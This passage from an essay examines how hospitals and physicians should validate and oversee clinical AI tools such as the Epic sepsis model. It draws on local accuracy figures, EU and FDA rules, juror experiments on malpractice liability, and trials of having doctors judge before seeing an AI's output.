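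| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no blood count was ready in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and only a local test would have revealed this. A doctor's duty to comply with the model also varies by site. With the same 10% treatment threshold, a doctor in Michigan could hold off treatment on fairly weak reassuring evidence, with a likelihood ratio below about 0.75, while a doctor in Oregon would need a ratio below about 0.3.

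The other figures exclude the patients in the last row. In Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis cases occurred when the model could not give a reliable score. A hospital's speed in drawing and processing blood therefore affects how many of its sepsis cases the tool can detect, and no developer can measure that in advance.

Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new, better version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. All four systems in the study had adjusted the new version to their own patients, so its performance without that step is unknown. The study didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

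Skipping the test may do the most harm at hospitals with the sickest patients. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the original model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, although a doctor might have expected it to be most useful there.

Local testing is limited in small hospitals because they have few cases, a problem its advocates tend to overlook. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 patients a year and gets the 356 alerts in the calculation above. It would find that 9% were correct, but with so few alerts the true figure could easily be from about 6% to 13%. A year's data wouldn't show whether a doctor should act on an alert alone. Small hospitals could pool their results, though this helps only if their patients are alike.

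### What else hospitals owe

The hospital chose the tool, holds the data needed to test it, and decides how many people work each shift, which is a good reason to give it most of the duty. De Proost and Pozzi (2024) offer another in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*. They start from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that to trust someone is to rely on her to do something and to believe that she has a commitment to do it.

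Hawley meant her account of trust, which is based on commitments, for individuals and saw no need for it for institutions. De Proost and Pozzi extend it to hospitals, which seems reasonable, since a hospital makes commitments to its patients just by admitting them. It also vouches for any algorithm it uses in their care. If patients from groups that medicine has treated badly then distrust the result, De Proost and Pozzi want people to look for the problem in the institution before looking for it in the patients.

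A hospital that has tested a tool must keep testing it. Drabiak notes that a software upgrade, a renamed field in the record or a rule that someone switched off by accident can introduce errors. Safety engineers in other industries write a "safety case", a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that a fixed document isn't enough for machine learning, because clinicians change how they work once they have the tool, which may make the document's assumptions false.

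Monitoring is also harder because clinicians change their behaviour in response to alerts. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If alerts prompted some of those orders, the model would have looked more accurate than it was. The researchers found that sepsis rates had stayed close to their historical levels, which is some reassurance. Testing the model silently before launch avoids this problem, but staff at these four sites already depended on sepsis alerts and didn't think they could turn them off.

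The hospital must also give clinicians time to disagree. With the new Epic model, staff would have to handle roughly 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. If each alert took five minutes to check, that would add up to between 1¾ and nearly 3 hours of work per case. Hospitals should suppress repeat alerts, but the remaining ones will be no more accurate. A hospital that switches on the alerts without providing this time itself creates the pressure that prevents its doctors from checking them.

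Money limits how much of this checking a hospital can do. Nurses who check alerts have less time for other work, and a poor hospital might do more good by hiring another nurse than by validating software. But a hospital that can't afford to find out whether the software works should probably not switch it on, because it has little basis for asking staff to follow the software.

### What physicians owe

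Rooksby's objection still leaves individual clinicians with a duty to maintain their own skills. A radiologist has to remain able to read scans unaided, because nobody else can maintain that ability for her. She can't fulfil this duty alone if her hospital runs the software on every scan, but she can ask for unaided cases and practise on those she gets.

Physicians should also report doubts, because they see things that are not in the record. *Artificial intelligence in health care* poses a dilemma. If clinicians form their own opinion every time, the system adds little, and if they accept its advice blindly, they give up most of their control and understanding. The dilemma seems too stark, because a second reading can be useful even to someone who has formed an opinion, but it fairly describes a ward where nobody has time to both form an opinion and consult the system.

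A report can be valuable even when the doctor can't tell whether she was right. Suppose ten doctors on different wards each report a single odd alert, all in patients on dialysis. None of them has enough evidence to distrust the tool, but someone who reads all ten reports has a good reason to test it on dialysis patients. This works only if the hospital has assigned someone to read them.

Rooksby points out that people who work in an epistemic niche don't spend all their working hours there. A doctor who can't question a score during a night shift can still tell her department the next week that the score gives odd results, or that the rota leaves no time to examine patients. Rooksby wants organisations to give staff time and training for this. She also suggests internal ombudsmen and anonymous complaints centres, so that subordinates can report when the group has neglected its duty.

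In the worst cases, physicians should refuse to work under such conditions. A doctor can seldom justify refusing in the middle of a shift, because it leaves patients without care. But the doctors of an intensive-care unit could tell the hospital that from next month they will not work with a warning system that nobody has validated on their patients. A trainee who said this alone would risk her career, so it makes more sense as a duty that physicians share. Senior doctors bear more of this duty because they risk less and managers are more likely to listen to them.

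According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, nobody involved both controls and understands the system's decisions well enough to be fully accountable in the traditional sense. It proposes revising the idea of moral responsibility. Dividing the duties in advance seems a less drastic solution. If a patient is harmed because no one had measured how often the alerts were correct, the hospital can be held accountable for not measuring it, even if nobody can explain the alert.

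### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides duties in a similar way. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output and decide to disregard or override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it may be dangerous, suspend its use and tell the developer.

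The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under European device law. This category includes much diagnostic software. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative usually falls outside it, because its maker doesn't offer it as a medical device.

None of these duties binds hospitals yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, developers of medical software must still comply with the ordinary device rules.

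Even in 2028, the right to override may not help much in the cases that worry the Delft philosophers. Their doctor in intensive care can already override the warning, but she has no grounds for doing so. She would need time and information from the hospital to find any, and Article 26 doesn't mention time. A hospital might argue that it complies by giving a well-trained doctor an override button and twelve seconds to use it, though a regulator could reply that she lacks the "necessary support".

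American law comes closer to a test of whether a clinician can assess an output. Since 2016, some decision-support software has not counted as a medical device, so it does not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify for this exemption, the software must, among other conditions, let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance on how it now applies these conditions.

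To review the basis of a recommendation, a clinician needs to know what data the software used, how it reached its conclusion and how well it has done in studies. She also needs time, so the FDA doesn't extend the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, such as sepsis alarms. This limit is much the same as the one in the Delft argument.

But a tool that fails the test can still reach hospitals, because it then counts as a device, which the FDA may clear for sale. The agency's review can give doctors better reason to think the tool is reliable, which should satisfy Durán and Jongsma. The review doesn't make doctors better able to check an output, though, so Pozzi and colleagues would still consider their dependence harmful.

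The 2026 guidance also loosened the rules in one respect. The FDA said it would generally not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That is sensible when only one treatment is reasonable, but whoever decides that there is only one may be settling a question of values that belongs to the doctor and the patient.

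### What medical bodies say

The AMA holds that AI should enhance human expertise, not replace it. Drabiak concludes that physicians must have final control, because American states regulate who may practise medicine and because physicians, unlike software, have legal and ethical duties to their patients. This is hard to disagree with, but it isn't enough, because a doctor can have final control and still lack the means to use it well.

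The AMA's liability policy, first adopted in 2019, is more specific and would place liability on those best able to know a system's risks and prevent harm. The AMA wants any person or organisation that makes the use of a system compulsory, and so stops physicians from reducing the risk, to bear the liability. A doctors' association has an obvious interest in this rule, but Rooksby's argument supports it, because a hospital that orders its staff to follow a score has taken the decision away from them.

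The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, places more responsibility on the physician. Under its 2024 guidance, physicians are responsible for how they use AI and should be able to give reasons for following its advice. This standard is close to the third view of dependence. Most doctors could meet it if "the tool has been right in four out of five cases like yours" counts as a reason and their hospital has measured that figure.

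### How liability rewards compliance

Courts could undermine doctors' independent judgement if they punished them for disagreeing with a tool. According to *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026), a patient might sue a doctor for following a wrong recommendation or for failing to use an accurate tool. A court might also look to the hospital, which is liable for its employees, or to the manufacturer, which is liable for defective products. When a doctor and a program arrive at a diagnosis together, it is hard to separate these kinds of liability.

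The two risks may not be equal. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers varied what the participants learned about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

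| What the participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed each time, but about 25 percentage points more of the participants blamed the radiologist when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too. The effect looks stronger than in the chemotherapy experiment that Tobia and colleagues devised and Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated, perhaps because the bleed seems easy to find when an AI has found it.

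A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept every positive output, even when she disagrees with it. If she accepts a false positive, the patient will probably have another scan that he didn't need, and few people sue over that. If only one in five of the AI's alerts is correct, she could rightly overrule it many times, but jurors would hear only about the bleed she missed, because her correct decisions harmed no one.

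The experiment covers only missed abnormalities, so it can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who harmed someone by following a false alarm. Its participants also read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Still, doctors' fear of juries can affect what they do even if it is mistaken.

The same team later tested whether the radiologist's own conduct made a difference. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a missed diagnosis. Nearly 75% thought that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan once, but only 53% did if she had read it twice. The study didn't look into the reasons, as Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes. Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign that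 she had thought for herself. If so, liability could also encourage independent judgement, though it might equally encourage a hurried second reading done only for the record.

Aiersilan wants hospitals to adopt protocols that formally shield clinicians who override a flawed recommendation. A hospital can promise not to discipline these clinicians and to pay for their legal defence, but it can't stop a patient from suing. Aiersilan also proposes treating the doctor and the AI together as the single entity responsible for a diagnosis. This seems a mistake. Software can't pay damages or explain itself to a family, so in practice the doctor would be held responsible for both, and the roles of the hospital and the developer would be overlooked.

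Error rates look more promising as a protection. In the brain-bleed case, participants became considerably more lenient when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, and Bernstein thinks such figures also make people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. But a radiologist can show a jury an error rate only if someone has measured it, and a rate from her own hospital will be much more convincing than one from the manufacturer. A hospital that validates its tools therefore also collects the evidence its doctors would need in court to defend disagreeing with the AI.

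## Working arrangements that preserve independent judgement

Knowing the AI's error rate at her hospital helps a doctor defend a disagreement with it, but she must first form an independent view. On a busy ward she may never do so, because the AI's output is already on the screen when she arrives. Hospitals can address this by changing when clinicians see the output, what they have to write down, whom they can call and how often they work without the tool.

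### Judging before seeing the output

In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, a news article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, Temple University psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus advises, "Do the work first, consult AI second." Software can enforce this by hiding the AI's output until the clinician has typed in a diagnosis or a risk estimate.

In the Delft argument, a clinician has to comply because she has nothing to weigh against the tool's record. That may change if she forms a view without the tool and can point to the findings behind it. But the tool is still opaque, and the arrangement helps only if she can form a useful view, so a doctor who can't predict circulatory failure gains little by writing down a guess.

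Trainees have a further reason to form their own judgement before consulting a model. In *Don’t let AI steal your first thought*, Nguyen (2026) worries that trainees who always start from a model's list of diagnoses will learn to edit such lists but not to make them. He cites a study of about 42.6 million American emergency visits for chest pain, of which only 5.1% were due to acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, and more than half had causes outside the heart. Much of the skill therefore lies in considering several explanations, and trainees get little practice at this if a model has already listed them.

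Medicine and aviation used forced reflection long before language models. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Researchers later tried similar methods on people using AI. In one experiment the paper reviews, people relied less on bad suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. People often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, so busy staff would probably look for ways around them.

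Forced reflection doesn't always reduce automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that making people commit to an answer first has reduced this bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in single decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly with participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

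### A trial that changed the order

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of whether clinicians should see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. Both groups could also see a comparison of the two opinions, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

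Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second. The answers the second group wrote before seeing any AI output scored 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with its help.

Physicians who judged a case first therefore still benefited from the AI. Hanhart and Zohar slightly overstate the result when they cite the trial as showing that this order, which protects trainees' learning, performs as well as the reverse. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored three points higher. That difference could be chance, but the confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points against it, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. This group also did significantly better, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis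 and next steps, which are the parts of a case that most affect a patient. That was one of several comparisons, on six written cases, and Everett and colleagues regard the whole trial as a source of hypotheses.

The trial also revealed a problem with having physicians judge first, which advocates of the approach had said little about. Physicians in the second group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model's opinion, which was meant to be independent, tended to follow theirs even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. If the AI repeats a physician's mistake, she may take that as confirmation that she was right.

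This should be fairly easy to fix. The software can analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer and hide the result until she has submitted hers, so the two opinions are independent. Prediction models can have the same fault in another form. The original Epic model, for example, used a doctor's antibiotic order to calculate the patient's risk.

The trial doesn't show whether judging first helps physicians catch the AI's mistakes, because the researchers planted none. The AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, so an order that made physicians worse at noticing its errors could still have raised their scores. Researchers would have to vary the order and plant errors in the same trial to test this.

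*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a teaching exercise in which 185 second-year medical students ranked their diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose, but because every student ranked diagnoses before using the chatbot, the exercise can't show whether judging first helped.

Judging first also takes longer. Physicians in the trial spent about ten and a half minutes on a case when the AI went first. Those who judged first took nearly a minute longer, or a minute and a half longer excluding six in that group who didn't follow the instructions. A minute and a half is a short delay for a difficult diagnosis, but it adds up to an hour over 40 cases.

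### Holding back part of the output

A hospital can also delay an output or withhold part of it permanently. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most "decision support" gives doctors little help because it presents a finished conclusion that competes with their own. Their main example is sepsis in children. Two children can have identical measurements at midnight, one recovering and the other getting worse, and a model that uses only those measurements will give them the same score. Showing a doctor how the measurements have changed would help her more than the score, and would leave the conclusion to her.

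Showing clinicians a model's measurements but not its conclusion weakens the pressure to comply, because there is no recommendation to refuse. This works best against automation bias in clinicians who could have judged for themselves. It does little for a doctor who can't draw the conclusion from the measurements, and it could harm her patient if the model's conclusion would have been correct.

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, argue that people can use a tool responsibly without constant effort, provided they are in a position to notice when it fails. They disagree with philosophers who would design AI so that people can never use it without noticing it. In their example, Saira is blind and wears a device that names the objects in front of her. After a year she no longer attends to the device. When it fails to name her kitchen table one day, she realises that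 it is faulty because she knows the table is there.

This is a good argument against making clinicians stop and reflect on every output. But Saira catches the error because she knows her own kitchen, and a doctor meeting a patient for the first time doesn't know the patient that well. The hospital has to warn the doctor, for instance by flagging that a blood count is missing or that the model wasn't tested on patients of this kind.

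### Giving reasons for agreeing

Many systems ask a clinician for a reason when she rejects an output but let her accept it with a click, which gives her an incentive to agree. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that incentive. Hanhart and Zohar give another argument for asking in both cases. In the hospital departments that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, disagreement prompted radiologists to examine an output. When a radiologist and the software agree, nothing prompts her to look again, and she becomes more confident whether or not she should.

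How much more confident she should be depends on what she and the tool based their opinions on. Take the earlier sepsis tool, on a ward where 5% of patients are septic. An alert raises the risk to 22%. Suppose the doctor also suspects sepsis, on findings three times as common in septic patients as in others. If her findings are independent of the model's, the odds become:

0.28 × 3 = 0.84

That is a risk of about 46%. But if she suspects sepsis because of the same pulse and temperature that the model used, her agreement adds nothing and the risk is still 22%. If her threshold for treatment is 10%, she should treat him in either case. The difference could matter a good deal when she decides whether to move him to intensive care or whether to keep looking for another cause.

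A useful reason for agreeing would therefore name something that wasn't in the tool's input. Typing reasons takes time, and staff who have to give one 30 times a night will soon paste in "agree with alert". A hospital might do better to ask for a reason for one agreement in 20, chosen at random, and have a senior colleague read the answers. I know of no trial of this in clinicians, though it resembles the forced reflection that helped in some of the earlier experiments.

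### A quick second opinion from a person

One part of Van den Hoven's pressure condition is that no one outside the niche can be brought in to help. A senior doctor who answers the telephone within two minutes removes that part. Hanhart and Zohar suggest that a clinician who disagrees with an opaque system should reason through the disagreement with other clinicians, because she can't do so with the system, and that supervisors should collect such disagreements for teaching.

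A colleague asked for a second opinion should hear about the patient before hearing the model's score. Otherwise the score influences both people, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The caller also has to describe what she found at the bedside, because a colleague at home with the same electronic record has little information that the model lacks. A second doctor won't help with a prediction that no doctor can check, such as whether a breast cancer will return.

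The route should also be open to nurses, radiographers and technicians. Hanhart and Zohar point out that these staff work with the same systems but have less standing to question an output. A nurse who has watched the patient all evening may have better grounds for doubt than anyone else on the ward. The main drawback is that someone senior has to be available at night and willing to be woken, often for a false alarm.

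### Practice, drills and tests without the tool

These arrangements all assume that the clinician still has judgement worth consulting. Scheduled work without the tool is meant to preserve that judgement, though it is unclear from the colonoscopy studies how much skill doctors lose. Hanhart and Zohar want trainees to have protected periods of unaided diagnosis, which they say do not disadvantage the patient. The trainee reads the image and records a conclusion before seeing the tool's output, and a supervisor settles any disagreement.

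Clinicians can read a stored image as often as they like, first unaided and then with the software, but this is harder in a live examination. An endoscopist who wanted to search the bowel unaided and then again with the software would have to examine the patient twice. If she leaves the software off, some patients may lose its benefit. A hospital could limit this loss by using recorded examinations for practice and leaving the software on for patients, but watching a video doesn't exercise the skill of steering the camera.

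Some skills may not be worth the effort of preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade of MetroHealth, an Ohio health system, recalls worrying that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. The example is encouraging, but those surgeons could see that there was a complication. Doctors who use a diagnostic tool are most at risk of losing the ability to notice that something has gone wrong.

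Hospitals can also run outage drills, in which ward staff work from bedside charts for an hour or two with the software's scores and summaries switched off. Someone would watch for patients who need the software back on. The drill would show whether staff can still decide whom to see first and whether they know where the paper charts are. Such drills seem to be untested as a way of preserving clinical judgement.

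A drill in which screens go blank prepares staff only for failures they can see. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes a hypothetical heart-screening system that works well for months, then suddenly begins to miss murmurs. By then, staff would have good reason to be less watchful. To practise catching such failures, they would need cases with planted errors, which a hospital could safely use only in simulations or with past patients' records.

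Auditing how clinicians perform without AI would show whether these arrangements work. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, points to airline pilots, who must pass simulator tests every six months. He told the AAMC that AI tools could similarly test or coach their users occasionally instead of only giving answers.

Audits need more cases than one might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from one success rate to another, by the usual approximation, each period needs this many cases:

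*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in the Polish study, would take about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the software arrives and another 820 afterwards. No hospital will get that many from one doctor just to check on her. It would have to pool results from its doctors, or use a set of recorded cases in which more patients have adenomas. Doctors who know they are being tested will also concentrate, so an audit may detect lost skill but miss lapses in attention, which seem at least as likely.

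### What to teach about AI outputs

Hospitals and medical schools more often respond with a course on how to appraise AI outputs. Hanhart and Zohar think most of these courses are misguided. They cite Norman, Pelaccia, Wyer and Sherbino's review of a decade of research, which found that teaching doctors about cognitive biases or general reflection does not consistently improve diagnostic accuracy. The exception is an exercise called deliberate reflection, in which the doctor lists the features of a case that support her leading diagnosis and those that count against it. They think it works because it makes her use specific medical knowledge. A course that tells clinicians to be critical of AI encourages an attitude without teaching the knowledge they need to act on it.

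They also object to the common aim of teaching "calibrated trust". They adopt Ferrario and colleagues' definition, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while checking it less. Teaching clinicians to trust outputs would therefore teach them to check less. A clinician may trust the developer, the regulator and the hospital, who have made commitments and can be held to them, but should decide case by case whether to rely on an output.

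One proposal is to teach clinicians about each tool much as medical schools teach drugs. A doctor must know when to use a drug, when not to and what harm it can do, but she needn't know how to synthesise it. The proposal's example is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. A resident gets a negative result for a 58-year-old who has had diabetes for 15 years, from a photograph near the lower limit of acceptable quality. The main trial found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, but the researchers had deliberately recruited extra patients with disease. The resident should be able to say whom the system was tested on, whether this patient resembles them, and when she would disregard the result. An examiner can mark those answers more easily than check whether she followed an instruction to reflect.

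This seems a clear improvement on general warnings, though the evidence against existing courses is indirect. Hanhart and Zohar cite research on doctors diagnosing patients, not checking software. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* can't settle whether the courses work either, since all its physicians had taken one. The comparison with drugs also fits IDx-DR much better than a chatbot, which has no fixed list of uses and may change from month to month.

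Hanhart and Zohar go too far when they say that performance figures can't by themselves justify relying on an output for an individual patient. Drug trials also measure effects in populations, and doctors use their results to treat individuals. If a doctor knows only that 22% of the alerts on her ward are correct, then 22% is her best estimate of the chance that an alert about a particular patient is correct, until she learns something more specific about that patient.

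Margaret Bearman and Rola Ajjawi, whom Hanhart and Zohar criticise, would teach a more general ability. They argue that human expertise is also untraceable, so learners should practise working with judgements whose reasoning they can't trace. Others tie the teaching to cases, which answers much of the complaint about generic courses. Medical Brief describes DEFT-AI, a framework for supervisors that covers diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on using AI. The supervisor asks the trainee, "How do you think the AI got there?" The trainee can only guess if the tool is opaque, but the question may lead her to consider the tool's limits and likely biases. An educator interviewed by the AAMC would build the teaching into the software, so that a trainee has to give her answer before the AI criticises it.

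### What hospitals and medical schools do now

Medical schools have mostly started by asking students to work through a problem before turning to AI. In written guidance, Youngjin Cho at the University of Georgia tells students to use their brains first and check AI second. Rohini Ganjoo at George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. Students at the University of Missouri may have to identify which parts of an AI's output are accurate and which are made up. The AAMC describes these teaching practices but reports no results for them.

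It isn't clear how much students and residents need the reminder. Cho says that over two years she has seen students turn immediately to ChatGPT or similar tools when they have a question. But in the AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, Dr Lomis says very few residents use AI for a quick answer, and that most use it for paperwork or to test their ideas. Both accounts are impressions, and they describe people at different stages of training.

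Hospitals' published accounts cover vetting AI tools and training staff more than working without AI. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health in Arizona reviews every AI tool before trainees can use it. Premier Health in Ohio teaches physicians how algorithms learn and when they might fail, according to *Ohio health system spreads AI literacy to physicians* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hanhart and Zohar could accept this training if it covers the tools those physicians actually use. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, Duke Health's chief health information officer, told a Newsweek conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and that part of his job is to work out which skills clinicians need to keep.

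Nguyen describes a programme at Mass General Brigham in Boston in which an AI agent takes a primary-care patient's history, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and sends the physician a summary before a remote consultation. This lets patients see someone quickly, which may well be worth a lot to them. But the physician can't form a judgement before the AI is involved, because the AI takes the history. She could at least read the patient's own answers before seeing the suggested diagnoses, if the software kept them separate.

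### A sepsis alert at ten past three

Suppose a sepsis alert goes off at 3.10 a.m. on a ward where 5% of patients are septic. The doctor is busy until 3.15 and the hospital wants a decision on antibiotics by 3.30, so she has 15 minutes. The hospital has adopted two of the arrangements above: she records her own view before she sees the score, and she can then ring a senior colleague.

| Check | Minutes | Does it fit? |
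|---|---|---|
| Examine the patient and record a view, with the score hidden | 6 | Yes |
| Ask the nurse what has changed since the evening | 1 | Yes |
| Open the score and look at its trend and any missing data | 2 | Yes |
| Ring the senior doctor | 4 | Yes |
| Bring a second doctor to the bedside | 25 | No |
| Wait for a laboratory result | 40 | No |
| Read the whole record | 60 | No |
| Find out how often alerts are right on this ward | Months | Only in advance |

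The clinician receives an urgent page to see the patient, with no mention of sepsis. She will still guess the reason if the ward's only urgent messages come from the sepsis tool. She finds a man with a fast pulse who is talking normally and says his hip hurts. She writes "probably pain", with her reasons. The nurse tells her that he has looked like this every night after walking to the toilet.

Then she opens the score. The ward has tested the tool, so she knows that an alert means a risk of about 22%. If her own findings have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, they lower his risk to about 12%, still above the 10% at which she should treat. If the nurse's information has a ratio of 0.6, the risk falls further, to about 8%, and she can justify waiting. She rings the senior doctor and describes the patient before mentioning the alert. They agree that she will examine him again in half an hour and treat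 him at once if he is worse.

That took 13 minutes, and she never found out why the score was high. She had grounds to disagree because she and the nurse knew things that weren't in the record. But the multiplication is valid only if the nurse's information adds to her own. If both rest on the same observation, that he has just been walking, his risk is still about 12% and she should give the antibiotics. The senior doctor may be more likely to notice this than someone who has been awake all night.

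The same doctor could not do most of this in intensive care, with three minutes to act on a warning of circulatory failure. Hanhart and Zohar accept that their sequence should not be used where minutes decide the outcome. She could look at the patient and check that the sensors were attached, and if she found nothing wrong she should follow the warning. The unit could still have its doctors practise afterwards by giving them the measurements from past cases without the warnings and asking what they would have done.

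Even on an ordinary ward, doctors could not spend 13 minutes on every alert. The updated Epic model produces roughly 21 to 35 alerts per case of sepsis, so a doctor would need between four and a half and seven and a half hours per case. A hospital could keep the full sequence for patients whose risk is close to the treatment threshold, where a bedside finding is most likely to change the decision. It could also raise the alert threshold, which would give doctors more time with each patient they are called to, but the tool would then miss more patients with sepsis.
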